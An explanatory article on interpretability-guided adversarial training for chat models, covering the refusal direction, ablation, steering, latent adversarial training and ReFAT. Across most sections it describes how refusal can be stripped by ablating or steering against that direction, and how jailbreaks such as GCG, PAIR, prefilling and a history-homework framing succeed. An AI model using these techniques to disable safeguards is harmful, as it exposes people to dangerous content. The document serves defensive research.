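# Adversarial safety training guided by interpretability

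## Adversaries that act inside a language model

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model more reliable by exposing it during training to disturbances chosen to make it fail. Much of the method comes from work on image classifiers, which can mislabel an image after a change too small for a person to notice. Chat models have a similar weakness, in that developers train them to refuse harmful requests but people keep finding phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get a harmful answer anyway. A developer can collect these phrasings and train the model to refuse them too, but the number of possible prompts is enormous, and new jailbreaks may look nothing like the ones collected.

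Adversarial training can disturb a language model's internal computation instead of its prompt. The trainer takes an ordinary harmful request, alters the numbers the model computes while processing it, and trains the model to refuse anyway. Usually an optimiser searches for the alteration by gradient, repeatedly working out which small change would most weaken the refusal and making that change. The alternative uses interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a network represent and how they produce its behaviour. If researchers already know an internal signal that refusal depends on, the trainer can remove that signal without a search.

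### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a list of numbers. A transformer, the design behind most current chat models, passes these lists through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. It is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, typically several thousand.

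Layers add to this vector; they do not replace it. If h⁽ˡ⁾ is a token's activation after layer l, then, leaving aside some details of normalisation,

h⁽ˡ⁾ = h⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ˡ⁾ + m⁽ˡ⁾

where a⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of the attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and m⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of a second module that works on each token separately. The running sum is the residual stream, a framing that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It matters here because whatever one layer writes into the stream stays there for later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it. Change the stream in the middle of the network and the change reaches everything downstream.

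Many interpretability methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space, and that how far an activation extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the idea's current popularity to a formulation from 2022. The assumption probably doesn't hold for every concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version, in which every feature has its own clean direction, almost certainly false for transformer language models, though a direction approximates some concepts well over a useful range. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Researchers therefore need to test whether a given behaviour has a usable direction, and the natural test is to move activations along the candidate direction and see whether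 the behaviour changes.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran that experiment in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, using 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, took the difference between the two averages at each layer, and kept the direction that worked best on separate validation prompts. When they erased this one direction from the residual stream, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, with little loss of other abilities. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. In an example from the forum post that preceded the paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Gemma 7B with the direction added declined to list five books on machine learning because doing so would be "unethical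 and potentially harmful".

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026), pushing Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations against the refusal direction raised the success rate of 572 harmful prompts from 3.8% to 99.0%.

Arditi and colleagues made no claim about what the direction represents. They called it the "refusal direction" for convenience, but the underlying concept might be harm, danger, or nothing a person would recognise. They did not know how the model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how later layers turn it into the words of a refusal. They were also unsure whether the finding would hold for larger models trained by other methods. Removing the direction disables refusal, but this does not show that refusal consists of that direction alone, because removing one necessary part can disable a process that has several. *There Is More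 to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) found geometrically distinct directions for different categories of refusal.

### Finding, removing and adding a direction

The usual estimate of the direction is the difference in means. Let A be a set of harmful prompts, B a set of harmless ones, and h(x) the activation at a chosen layer on the last token of prompt x, the point at which the model is about to reply. Then

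d = (average of h(x) over A) − (average of h(x) over B),  r = d / ‖d‖

where ‖d‖ is the length of d, so that r has length 1. The choice of A and B is less innocent than it looks. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), which applies the same formulas to the newer Qwen3-8B and to Llama-3.1-8B, contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not refuse. Models answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones, so the two contrasts need not give quite the same vector.

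Directional ablation removes from an activation whatever part of it lies along r:

h′ = h − r(rᵀh)

Here rᵀh is a single number, the distance that h extends along r. Steering adds a fixed multiple of the direction instead:

h′ = h + αr

with α positive to strengthen refusal and negative to weaken it.

A two-dimensional example shows how ablation differs from steering. Suppose harmful prompts average (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives r = (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average's position along r is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the harmless average's is 1.4. A new request produces the activation h = (7, 1), whose position along r is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5, closer to the harmful average. Ablation subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) and leaves h′ = (4, −3), whose position along r is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. The component of h at right angles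 to r is unchanged. Steering h with α = −2 would give (5.8, −0.6), at position 3. Steering moves every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation moves each one by the amount needed to bring its position along r to zero.

Harmless prompts in this example average 1.4 along the direction, not zero, so the ablated activation resembles neither kind of request on this axis. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) reports that model performance dropped markedly in small early experiments that only zeroed the direction. Its ablation attack therefore adds back the harmless average, which gives (4.84, −1.88) in the example.

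The effect depends on where one applies the operation as well as on the formula. Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction r at every layer and every token, which prevents the model from representing it anywhere, but added it at only one layer. They also showed that editing the weights so that no component writes along r has the same effect as ablation, permanently. This edit is now widely known as abliteration.

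### Training as a contest between two optimisers

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that is large when a model with weights θ responds badly to input x, where y is the response the trainer wants. Let S be the set of disturbances δ that the adversary may use. Training then aims at

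min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over training examples. Read it from the inside out. For each example the adversary picks the allowed disturbance that does the most harm, and the trainer adjusts the weights so that this worst case becomes less bad. The attraction is the guarantee: if the loss is small for every δ in S, no attack in S can succeed. The guarantee covers S and nothing else.

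Latent adversarial training, or LAT, uses the same objective but applies δ to an activation. Write L(h + δ) for the loss when the model carries on computing from the altered activation. In the version of Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, the adversary may use any δ up to a given size ε:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(h + δ) ]

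No formula gives the inner maximum, so a gradient-search adversary approximates it step by step. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), for instance, uses 16 gradient steps to adjust disturbances at four places in the network, with a size limit of 6.0 on the disturbances. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through the model.

A guided adversary that knows the refusal direction has no such problem to solve. It always plays the same move, δᵣ = −r(rᵀh), and the objective shrinks to

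min over θ of E[ L(h + δᵣ) ]

Without the inner maximization, the method is ordinary training on refusals, carried out while the model lacks the signal it normally uses to refuse. Yu and colleagues count 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass for their method of this kind, compared with 11 of each for LAT. Removing the signal also targets a weakness that researchers have already demonstrated, whereas a search starting from nothing has to rediscover it for every example.

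The price follows from one line of arithmetic. If δᵣ belongs to the set S that the search would have covered, then

L(h + δᵣ) ≤ max over δ in S of L(h + δ)

because a maximum over a set is at least as large as the value at any one member. Training against δᵣ pushes down the left-hand side. The right-hand side can stay as high as it was.

A first-order approximation shows how big the gap might be. For small δ, the loss is roughly L(h) + gᵀδ, where g is the gradient. The most harmful δ of length ε points along g and raises the loss by ε‖g‖. A step of the same length along a fixed direction raises it by ε‖g‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between that direction and g. At 60 degrees, the fixed step raises the loss half as much as the most harmful one. In a space of several thousand dimensions, a random direction is nearly always almost perpendicular to g, so a step along it barely changes the loss.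 Knowing the mechanism therefore helps a great deal in choosing a harmful direction, but that direction gives the maximum increase only if it coincides with g. For disturbances as large as a full ablation, the approximation is only a rough guide.

Work on image classifiers gives reasons for caution about adversaries that use little compute. Before Mądry and colleagues, trainers often replaced the inner search with a single gradient step, and the resulting defences had known shortcomings against stronger attacks. Training a model to resist one set of attacks can even make it less robust to attacks outside that set. Casper and colleagues trained an image model against size-limited changes to its input and then tested it on 18 other kinds of attack. At most checkpoints of most runs, the model resisted those attacks less well than before the training.

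### Why the larger set may promise less than it seems to

All of this compares a fixed direction with the true maximum, which gradient search does not necessarily find. The search climbs until no small step helps, and it may then be at only a local peak. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of five images per dataset. The peaks lay far apart but had very similar heights, which is reassuring, although they noted that isolated higher peaks could exist. Those were small image problems, and it is much less clear whether a dozen or so gradient steps inside a language model do as well.

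Some results suggest that gradient search leaves the refusal direction exposed. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been through LAT. It answered none of the harmful prompts when they forced its reply to begin with a compliant word, but 91.0% when they steered against the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues measured 45.0% success for ablation against a LAT model, compared with 53.3% for the original. The search may have got stuck before finding ablation, or ablation may have been outside S. The model that Yu and colleagues tested was trained with the recipe in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024). In that recipe, the adversary acts at a few layers, on prompt tokens only, and under a size limit, while ablation acts at every layer, on every token, and by whatever distance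 it needs. In the two-dimensional example, ablation moved the activation by 5, so an adversary with a limit of 4 could not have tried it. If ablation was outside S, the inequality above does not apply to it. The published numbers don't show which explanation is right, but under either one the guided adversary covers a weakness that the larger-looking set left open.

The other complaint about gradient search is that it may waste effort on activations that no prompt would ever produce. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that many internal states are unreachable from real inputs, but saw this as part of the reason for the method, because a looser search might expose failures that nobody has yet found a prompt for. They still clipped each altered activation to the range seen in the current batch to keep the search out of irrelevant regions. They wanted robustness to jailbreaks and other unexpected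 inputs, and used altered activations as a stand-in for these. The attacker they had in mind does not change activations directly.

This complaint applies to guided adversaries as well. Mishra and colleagues proved that a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt, even when the steering vector is a difference in means. There are only countably many prompts, so they produce only countably many points in a continuous activation space, and a point shifted by some vector has almost no chance of landing exactly on another. The proof covers only exact matches. A prompt whose activation came close might have the same effect on behaviour, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work. Their experiments on three small models give some idea of the answer. When they searched for the tokens whose activations were nearest to the steered ones, they mostly recovered the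 original prompt, which the model still refused.

They also filled a prompt with up to 64 examples of compliance until Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct stopped refusing, and found that its activations moved further from the steered ones as the attack began to work. I would be cautious about this last result, because a long prefix changes an activation in many ways unrelated to refusal, and the distance they measured includes all of those changes.

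Neither kind of adversary imitates a prompt exactly. The case for targeting the refusal direction depends on real jailbreaks weakening the same signal, even if they also change much else, so that a model that can refuse without the signal will withstand them. This claim needs testing on attacks that were not used in training.

### Tests and measures

Five kinds of test recur in this literature. They differ in how much access the attacker needs, which affects how to interpret the results. For example, anyone can ablate a model whose weights are public, but not one they can reach only through a chat interface.

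| Test | What it checks | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes (chiefly GCG, greedy coordinate gradient) | Whether refusal survives extra text that an automated search has tuned against the model | Weights, for the search |
| Rewriting by another model (chiefly PAIR) | Whether refusal survives repeated rewording by a second language model that sees the replies | Chat |
| Human-written templates | Whether refusal survives framings that people have devised and passed around | Chat |
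| Prefilling | Whether the model can still refuse once its reply has a compliant opening | Control over the start of the reply |
| Ablation | Whether refusal survives without the refusal direction | Weights |

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers under a given attack. This rate depends heavily on what counts as an answer. Mishra and colleagues report 99.0% for steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct, based on matching phrases in the replies. Yu and colleagues report 53.3% for ablation on the same model, based on the average of three classifier models. The prompts and interventions also differ, so the judging method does not explain the whole gap, but success rates from different papers are not directly comparable. Automated judges also make mistakes. Sheshadri and colleagues checked theirs by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the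 attacks it counted as successful may have been false positives.

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. They often use XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that sound risky. Many papers instead report the share of these questions that the model answers, so higher is better. The usual benchmarks for general capability are MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and MT-Bench, which scores open-ended replies. Both are old and no longer distinguish the strongest models, but comparing a model's scores before and after safety training can still show whether the training damaged it.

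## Latent adversarial training by gradient search

Guided adversaries are usually compared with LAT. It began as a defence for image classifiers against small changes to pixels, has been used that way since at least 2018, and takes little compute. Casper and colleagues applied it to language models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their adversary was untargeted: it searched for the disturbance that most raised the model's loss on an acceptable text, without aiming for any particular output. In the experiment closest to chat safety, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on a mixture of acceptable and unacceptable text, then on acceptable text alone while disturbing layer 4 of 32. They measured how much the model lost its ability to predict the unacceptable text. On one dataset, LAT did better than training with the same kind of attack on token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. On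 the other, there was no clear difference between the methods. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and they found that the results were sensitive to the choice of layer.

An untargeted adversary can make a refusal less likely just by turning the reply into nonsense, and a model that learns to resist this has not necessarily learned to resist a jailbreak. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore gave the adversary a specific harmful answer as a target, which the disturbance has to make more likely.

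### One round of targeted training

The training data consist of triples: a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer z. Sheshadri and colleagues had language models write all three. Let h stand for the activations that the request produces at the attacked layers, and P(y | h + δ) for the probability of the refusal once the adversary has added δ. The adversary looks for the δ that minimises

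A(δ) = −log P(z | h + δ) − log(1 − P(y | h + δ))

The first term falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely, the second as the refusal becomes less likely. The model then trains on the same expression with the two answers exchanged:

D(θ) = −log P(y | h + δ) − log(1 − P(z | h + δ))

A round of training goes as follows.

1. Run the model on a batch of harmful requests.
2. Take a gradient step on the disturbance, δ ← δ − η∇A(δ), where η is the step size.
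3. If δ is now longer than the limit ε, shrink it back to length ε. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
4. Hold δ fixed and adjust the model's weights to reduce D.
5. Adjust the weights on harmless conversations too, with no disturbance present, so that the model stays helpful.

The search lets the model learn more from the same request. For example, suppose the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful answer 0.01. D is then about 0.12, which leaves little to learn. If the adversary finds a δ that changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.5, D rises to 2.3, and the model has a large error to correct.

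For the jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues attacked layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate limit on the size of the attack at each layer. They chose four evenly spaced layers after finding that attacking several usually worked better than attacking one. The adversary disturbs only the tokens of the request, because the adversary and the model learn from different answers to the same request. In step 5, they trained Llama-2 on ordinary helpful replies, but penalized Llama-3 whenever its predictions on harmless conversations drifted from those of the original model. The penalty generally preserved performance better.

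In the LAT baseline of *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, the adversary acts on the embeddings and on layers 8, 16 and 24. It takes 16 steps with a step size η of 0.001, and the model then takes four training steps, so about 16 of every 20 passes through the model on harmful data are used for the adversary's search. Training lasts 500 steps and changes only low-rank adapters, small matrices added to the existing weights.

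He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that even eight search steps take about two-thirds of LAT's computation. They worked with language models used as classifiers, and ran the search on a smaller copy of the model, made by pruning the quarter of the feed-forward neurons that mattered least to the loss. This cut the computation per training step by about 20%. Their method falls between the two kinds of adversary, since it uses knowledge of the network to reduce the computation needed for the search but does not replace the search.

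### Jailbreak results

Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with latent and embedding attacks added to ordinary refusal training, and compared the result with refusal training alone. They did not test latent attacks alone on this model. The figures below are percentages, and those for the two trained models are averages over three training runs. AutoPrompt is an older attack related to GCG, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

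| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU (higher is better) | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement on four of the six attacks, and for all of it on direct requests. On PAIR, however, refusal training alone did worse than the original model, and only the adversarial version did better. The adversarial version scored 2.6 points lower on MMLU than refusal training alone and required nine times as many passes through the model. Because it added embedding and latent attacks together, these figures don't show how much of the gain came from the latent attacks.

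Nine times the compute is still small by the standards of adversarial training on text. On Llama-2-7B-chat, Sheshadri and colleagues also ran R2D2, which trains against GCG suffixes that it keeps optimising as the model changes. LAT matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes.

Giving the adversary a target helped slightly or not at all against most attacks, but helped a lot against prefilling and GCG. Those two attacks push the model towards a compliant opening, which may be why training against compliant answers helps more there.

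The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparisons between columns. With a second automated judge, PAIR's success rate against the original Llama-3 was 54.0%, six times the figure in the table, though the ranking of the methods stayed similar. Sheshadri and colleagues also manually jailbroke their own Llama-3 model by presenting a question about petrol bombs as history homework. They applied the same method to backdoors and to making models forget dangerous knowledge, and warned that it is hard to tune because the results depended on the dataset, the layers and the size limit.

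### Results when others retrain it

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* applied latent adversarial training (LAT) to four models and tested them on 12 jailbreaks. Its safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the replies. On Qwen-2.5-7B, LAT raised safety from 53.3 to 79.5 and did little damage. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised safety from 67.5 to 99.8, but the score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell from 84.5 to 17.4, and the replies' readability rating fell from 99.8 to 31.6. Gemma-2-9B was in between, with safety at 99.3 and IFEval down from 81.1 to 25.7. A near-perfect safety score means less when the model has partly stopped writing coherent text, because garbled replies contain little that could harm anyone.

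MMLU would have missed most of this loss of instruction-following, since Gemma-2-9B's score fell by only 1.8 points. Sheshadri and colleagues relied on MMLU, MT-Bench and compliance with harmless requests, so they could have missed a similar loss, although their Llama-3 model's MT-Bench score barely changed.

The settings may be the cause. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the size limit by trying several, while the later paper lists a single limit for all four models. The later paper also writes the objective differently, replacing −log(1 − P(z | h + δ)) with log P(z | h + δ). The original term levels off at zero once the harmful answer is very unlikely. The replacement keeps falling as P(z) shrinks, so the model can keep reducing its loss by making the harmful answer less probable, long after this stops mattering for safety. The written objective also leaves out the harmless conversations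 of step 5. If the formula is shorthand for the original code, neither difference in the objective explains the problem, but if the training followed it literally, damage to fluency would be expected.

A more recent comparison found a different and milder side effect, over-refusal. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, trained three models with targeted LAT and tested them on OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Refusals rose from 10.0% to 38.4% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 5.6% to 21.5% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Instruction-following, measured on a different benchmark, declined little. Sheshadri and colleagues had found almost no over-refusal on the harmless requests they used (their Llama-3 model answered 99.8% of them), so measured over-refusal depends a good deal on how closely the harmless prompts resemble harmful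 ones.

Chen and colleagues also found that LAT does little against CodeChameleon, an attack that hides a request inside a programming task. On Llama-3, LAT cut the average harmfulness score under GCG from 29.8 to 4.5 out of 100, but under CodeChameleon only from 22.3 to 19.2. They argue that each search aims at one fixed harmful answer, so the model trains against direct compliance and little else. When they replaced the target with a set of disturbances that push later activations far from their usual values in as many different ways as possible, the CodeChameleon score dropped to 8.3. This supports their explanation, though the evidence comes from the developers of the rival method. Removing the target is also not enough by itself, since methods that ablate the refusal direction have no target answer either and scored about as badly as LAT on this attack.

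### What LAT does to the refusal direction

Jailbreak tests don't show what the training changes inside the model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the released model with its ordinary safety fine-tuning, one with further adversarial training on the embeddings, and one with LAT. They used Casper and colleagues' code and disturbed layer 4, so this is the older, untargeted LAT. The findings may not hold for the targeted method.

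Abbas and colleagues took activations from each version of the model at the last token of 100 pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless in each pair. They then applied singular value decomposition to the 100 differences, which finds a set of perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the total variation each accounts for. If all pairs differed in the same way, the first direction would account for all of it. The first two directions accounted for 49% and 5% in the released model, 44% and 5% after embedding training, and 54% and 20% after LAT. The researchers had expected LAT to scatter the refusal signal, but it concentrated the signal in these two directions. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, so the differences partly reflect topic and wording, not only refusal.

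Next, they computed each version's refusal direction at layer 14 and ablated it at all layers and tokens. They also tried directions from one version on the others. The table gives the percentage of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused.

| Model under attack | Released model's direction | Embedding-trained model's direction | LAT model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 20.4 | not reported | 10.8 |
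| Embedding-trained model | 24.0 | 38.1 | 13.7 |
| LAT model | 25.8 | not reported | 16.9 |

Of the available directions, the LAT model's does the most damage to every model. Yet the LAT model refuses most often in both columns where all three models are attacked with the same direction. When each model is attacked with its own direction, the LAT model refuses least often, at 16.9% of requests, compared with 20.4% for the released model and 38.1% for the embedding-trained model.

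These results are compatible because the refusal rate depends both on how good the direction is and on how robust the model is to losing it. Attacking each model with its own direction mixes the two. The embedding-trained model looks strong on that test mainly because its own direction is poor; with the LAT model's direction, its refusal rate falls to 13.7%. The LAT model is slightly more robust than the others, but its own direction is also the most effective for an attack. An attacker with access to the weights can use any direction, so the lowest figure in each row is the relevant measure of security. The LAT model does best on this measure, at 16.9% against 13.7% and 10.8%.

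However, the LAT model's lead over the embedding-trained model is not secure, because it is only 1.7 percentage points under the released model's direction and the 95% confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. The finding about the direction is firmer. Switching to the LAT model's direction lowers refusal by 9 to 10 points in all three models, and the intervals do not overlap. Even these intervals cover only the choice of test prompts, so a second LAT run could still turn out differently. Layer 14 was the most effective layer for all three versions, so an unlucky choice of layer probably does not explain the result. But these are three versions of one 2023 model, so they can only show that LAT may concentrate refusal in this way, not that it usually does.

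*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) offers similar evidence from a different small model, OLMo-2-1B. It links fragile refusal to training data in which refusals keep starting with the same words. Varied openings can spread the changes over more directions, as measured by stable rank, and make refusal harder to ablate. For the differences that Abbas and colleagues measured, stable rank is 1 divided by the first direction's share, which gives about 1.9 for the LAT model, 2.0 for the released model and 2.3 for the embedding-trained one. The models' refusal rates under their own directions follow the same order. However, three points are weak evidence of a trend, and Labunets measured a related but different quantity, the stable rank of gradients and activation changes during training.

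Abbas and colleagues suggest that disturbances during training make the model explore more of its activation space and so learn a more complete representation of refusal. The size limit on the disturbances is another possible explanation, which their experiments do not test. If no disturbance can be longer than ε, a model can protect its refusals by making the signal for them larger than ε, and a single strong direction would be enough. Ablation has no size limit, so a larger signal would not protect against it.

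## Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT)

Yu and colleagues developed refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which ablates a model's refusal direction during training to help it withstand such ablation later. They call this direction the "refusal feature".

Yu and colleagues wanted a model that resists both ablation and jailbreak prompts. Jailbreak prompts were the main concern, since only someone who holds the weights can ablate. They argued that jailbreaks work by weakening the refusal direction, and that removing this direction is close to the worst thing an adversary could do to the activations. Their evidence for the first claim is much stronger than their evidence for the second.

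### What jailbreaks do to the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues worked with three chat models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Gemma-7B-it. At every layer of each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between 500 harmful instructions from AdvBench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. They then took 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection for testing attacks, and rewrote them with GCG, PAIR, a set of human-written templates, and AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly varies prompts and keeps the ones that work best.

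For each attack they kept only the prompts that succeeded and measured how far the attack had moved the activations on average:

v = (average of h over attacked prompts) − (average of h over the original requests)

If an attack works by weakening the refusal signal, v should point roughly opposite to the refusal direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between v and the reversed refusal direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a baseline, Yu and colleagues split their AdvBench and Alpaca prompts into two random groups and used the difference between the groups in place of the refusal direction. For all four attacks, the cosine was well above this baseline in every layer except the earliest. When they plotted the activations in two dimensions, the attacked prompts moved closer to the harmless ones in the upper layers.

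The alignment is only partial, however. In the published plots, the cosine stays below about 0.6 at every layer of Llama and Mistral, though it goes higher in Gemma. The square of the cosine is the share of the shift's squared length that lies along the refusal direction, so a cosine of 0.6 means 36%. Most of the shift in Llama and Mistral is therefore in other directions. Much of that is probably unrelated to refusal, because a role-play template or a string of odd tokens also changes a prompt's length, topic and style, but we can't tell from the cosine which part of the shift matters. Yu and colleagues also left out the prompts that failed. If failed attacks move activations just as far towards the harmless side, the shift does not explain why the others succeed.

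A second experiment tested cause and effect. Yu and colleagues ran the successful jailbreaks again while holding each activation's position along the refusal direction at the average for the original requests:

h′ = h − r(rᵀh) + mr

where m is that average position. In the two-dimensional example from earlier, harmful prompts average 6.4 along r. If a jailbreak brought a request down to position 2, this operation would put it back at 6.4 and leave everything else that the attack had changed. Success rates fell sharply for all four attacks on all three models. Whatever else these jailbreaks do to the activations, it is mostly not enough when the position along this one direction stays where it was.

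This result may only show that restoring the direction forces a refusal, whatever the jailbreak did. Arditi and colleagues had shown that adding the direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, and restoring it moves a prompt to roughly the same place. Yu and colleagues checked that the models still worked under the intervention. Llama's MMLU score went from 65.9 to 65.5 and its MT-Bench score from 7.24 to 7.07, and the other two models changed about as little. A model that refused everything would do badly on MT-Bench, so restoration does not cause blanket refusal. But MT-Bench questions are obviously harmless. A better control would be harmless requests that look risky, such as those in XSTest, and Yu and colleagues report no such test for restoration.

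### Is ablation the worst case?

Yu and colleagues also write that ablation "approximates the worst-case perturbation". To test this, they needed a score for how strongly a model prefers refusing to complying. The score they print is

z = log P(refusal) / log P(harmful answer)

and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 has the same formula. It behaves the wrong way round, because both logarithms are negative. Suppose the harmful answer has a probability of 0.01 and the probability of the refusal rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The model has become safer, yet z falls from 0.15 to 0.02. They presumably meant the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which is a difference:

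s = log P(refusal) − log P(harmful answer)

This score rises from 3.9 to 4.5 in the same example. The mistake does not affect ReFAT's training, which uses a different loss.

For every HarmBench request that a model refused, the ReFAT researchers ran the model 100 times, each time adding a different vector of length 1 to the residual stream. Of these vectors, 99 were random and one was the refusal direction. They ranked the vectors by how much each one lowered the safety score, and averaged the refusal direction's rank over all the requests. A rank of 100 would mean it lowered the score more than every random vector did. They concluded that refusal directions computed at the last few layers come close to the worst case.

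The ranking formula seems to contain another slip. As printed, it adds the refusal direction, which should strengthen refusal, whereas an attacker would subtract it. The two slips cancel out, because adding the direction makes refusal likelier, which lowers the printed z, and a low z counts as damage in the ranking. Taken literally, the formulas would rank highest the vector that strengthened refusal the most. The code may be correct and the formulas misprinted, or the experiment may have measured the opposite of what its description suggests. The difference hardly matters for very small vectors, because reversing a small vector roughly reverses its effect.

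The choice of comparison directions matters more. Activations in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 entries, so the cosine between a random direction and the gradient g is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016. The closest of 99 random directions to g typically has a cosine of only about 0.04. By the first-order approximation used earlier, a vector in that direction does about 4% as much damage as the most harmful vector of the same length. Any direction within about 88 degrees of g would therefore usually do more damage than any of the 99.

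A top rank therefore shows that the refusal direction is much more harmful than a random one, which the ablation experiments of Arditi and colleagues had already established. Another vector could still do up to 25 times as much damage. The natural comparison is with a perturbation of the same length found by gradient search, which LAT computes at every training step, but Yu and colleagues did not make it.

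The test vectors also had a length of only 1. Prompts in the last layers of Llama-3-8B are spread over more than 20 units along the refusal direction, so a typical ablation is much larger. The directions with the best ranks came from the last few layers, while ReFAT perturbs three-quarters of the network.

### The training loop

The training data consist of 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dialogue dataset. Yu and colleagues added 150 XSTest questions, with answers generated by Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

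Let x be a harmful request and y its refusal, and let x′ be a harmless request and y′ its helpful answer. H(x) stands for the model's activations on x at all layers, and R for the set of mean differences, one for each layer. The loss is

L = −p E[log P(y | H(x) − R)] − (1 − p) E[log P(y | H(x))] − E[log P(y′ | H(x′))]

The first term trains the model to refuse when the refusal feature is removed, the second trains it to refuse when the feature is intact, and the third trains it to be helpful. The feature is removed with probability p = 0.5.

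1. Draw a batch of harmful requests and a batch of harmless ones.
2. At every fourth step, run 32 harmful and 32 harmless training prompts through the current model and recompute R.
3. Toss a coin. On heads, subtract R from the activations of all the harmful requests in the batch. On tails, leave them alone.
4. Compute the loss on the refusals and the helpful answers. Harmless requests always run undisturbed.
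5. Update the weights once.

In half of the steps, harmful requests look much like harmless ones along the refusal direction, so the model must use some other difference to decide which to refuse and which to answer. That difference could be the harm itself or anything else that separates the two datasets, such as topic or phrasing. The XSTest questions discourage the model from relying on these other differences, since they resemble harmful requests but call for an answer.

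The disturbance applies to layers 8 to 32 of Llama and Mistral and layers 7 to 28 of Gemma, roughly the last three-quarters of each network. Training updates only low-rank adapters and makes one pass through the data. Longer training tended to raise the average attack success rate, which Yu and colleagues attributed to overfitting. They chose p and the layers by trying four options for each on 40 AdvBench requests. After training, the model runs with nothing removed from its activations.

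ReFAT recomputes R because the weights keep changing, so a direction measured at the start may no longer be the one the model uses. This seems prudent, though *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later reported far better results for its own method with a single direction fixed in advance.

By the pass counts given earlier, LAT needs about 9 times as many passes per training step as ReFAT. R2D2 needs 2,566 forward and 6 backward passes per step, about 1,030 times ReFAT's total. Yu and colleagues report ratios of 10 and 1,700, but the second holds only for forward passes.

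### Training and testing use different operations

The loss subtracts the whole mean difference from every harmful request, which is steering as defined earlier. The ablation attack that Yu and colleagues use for testing instead sets every request's position along that direction to the average for harmless requests.

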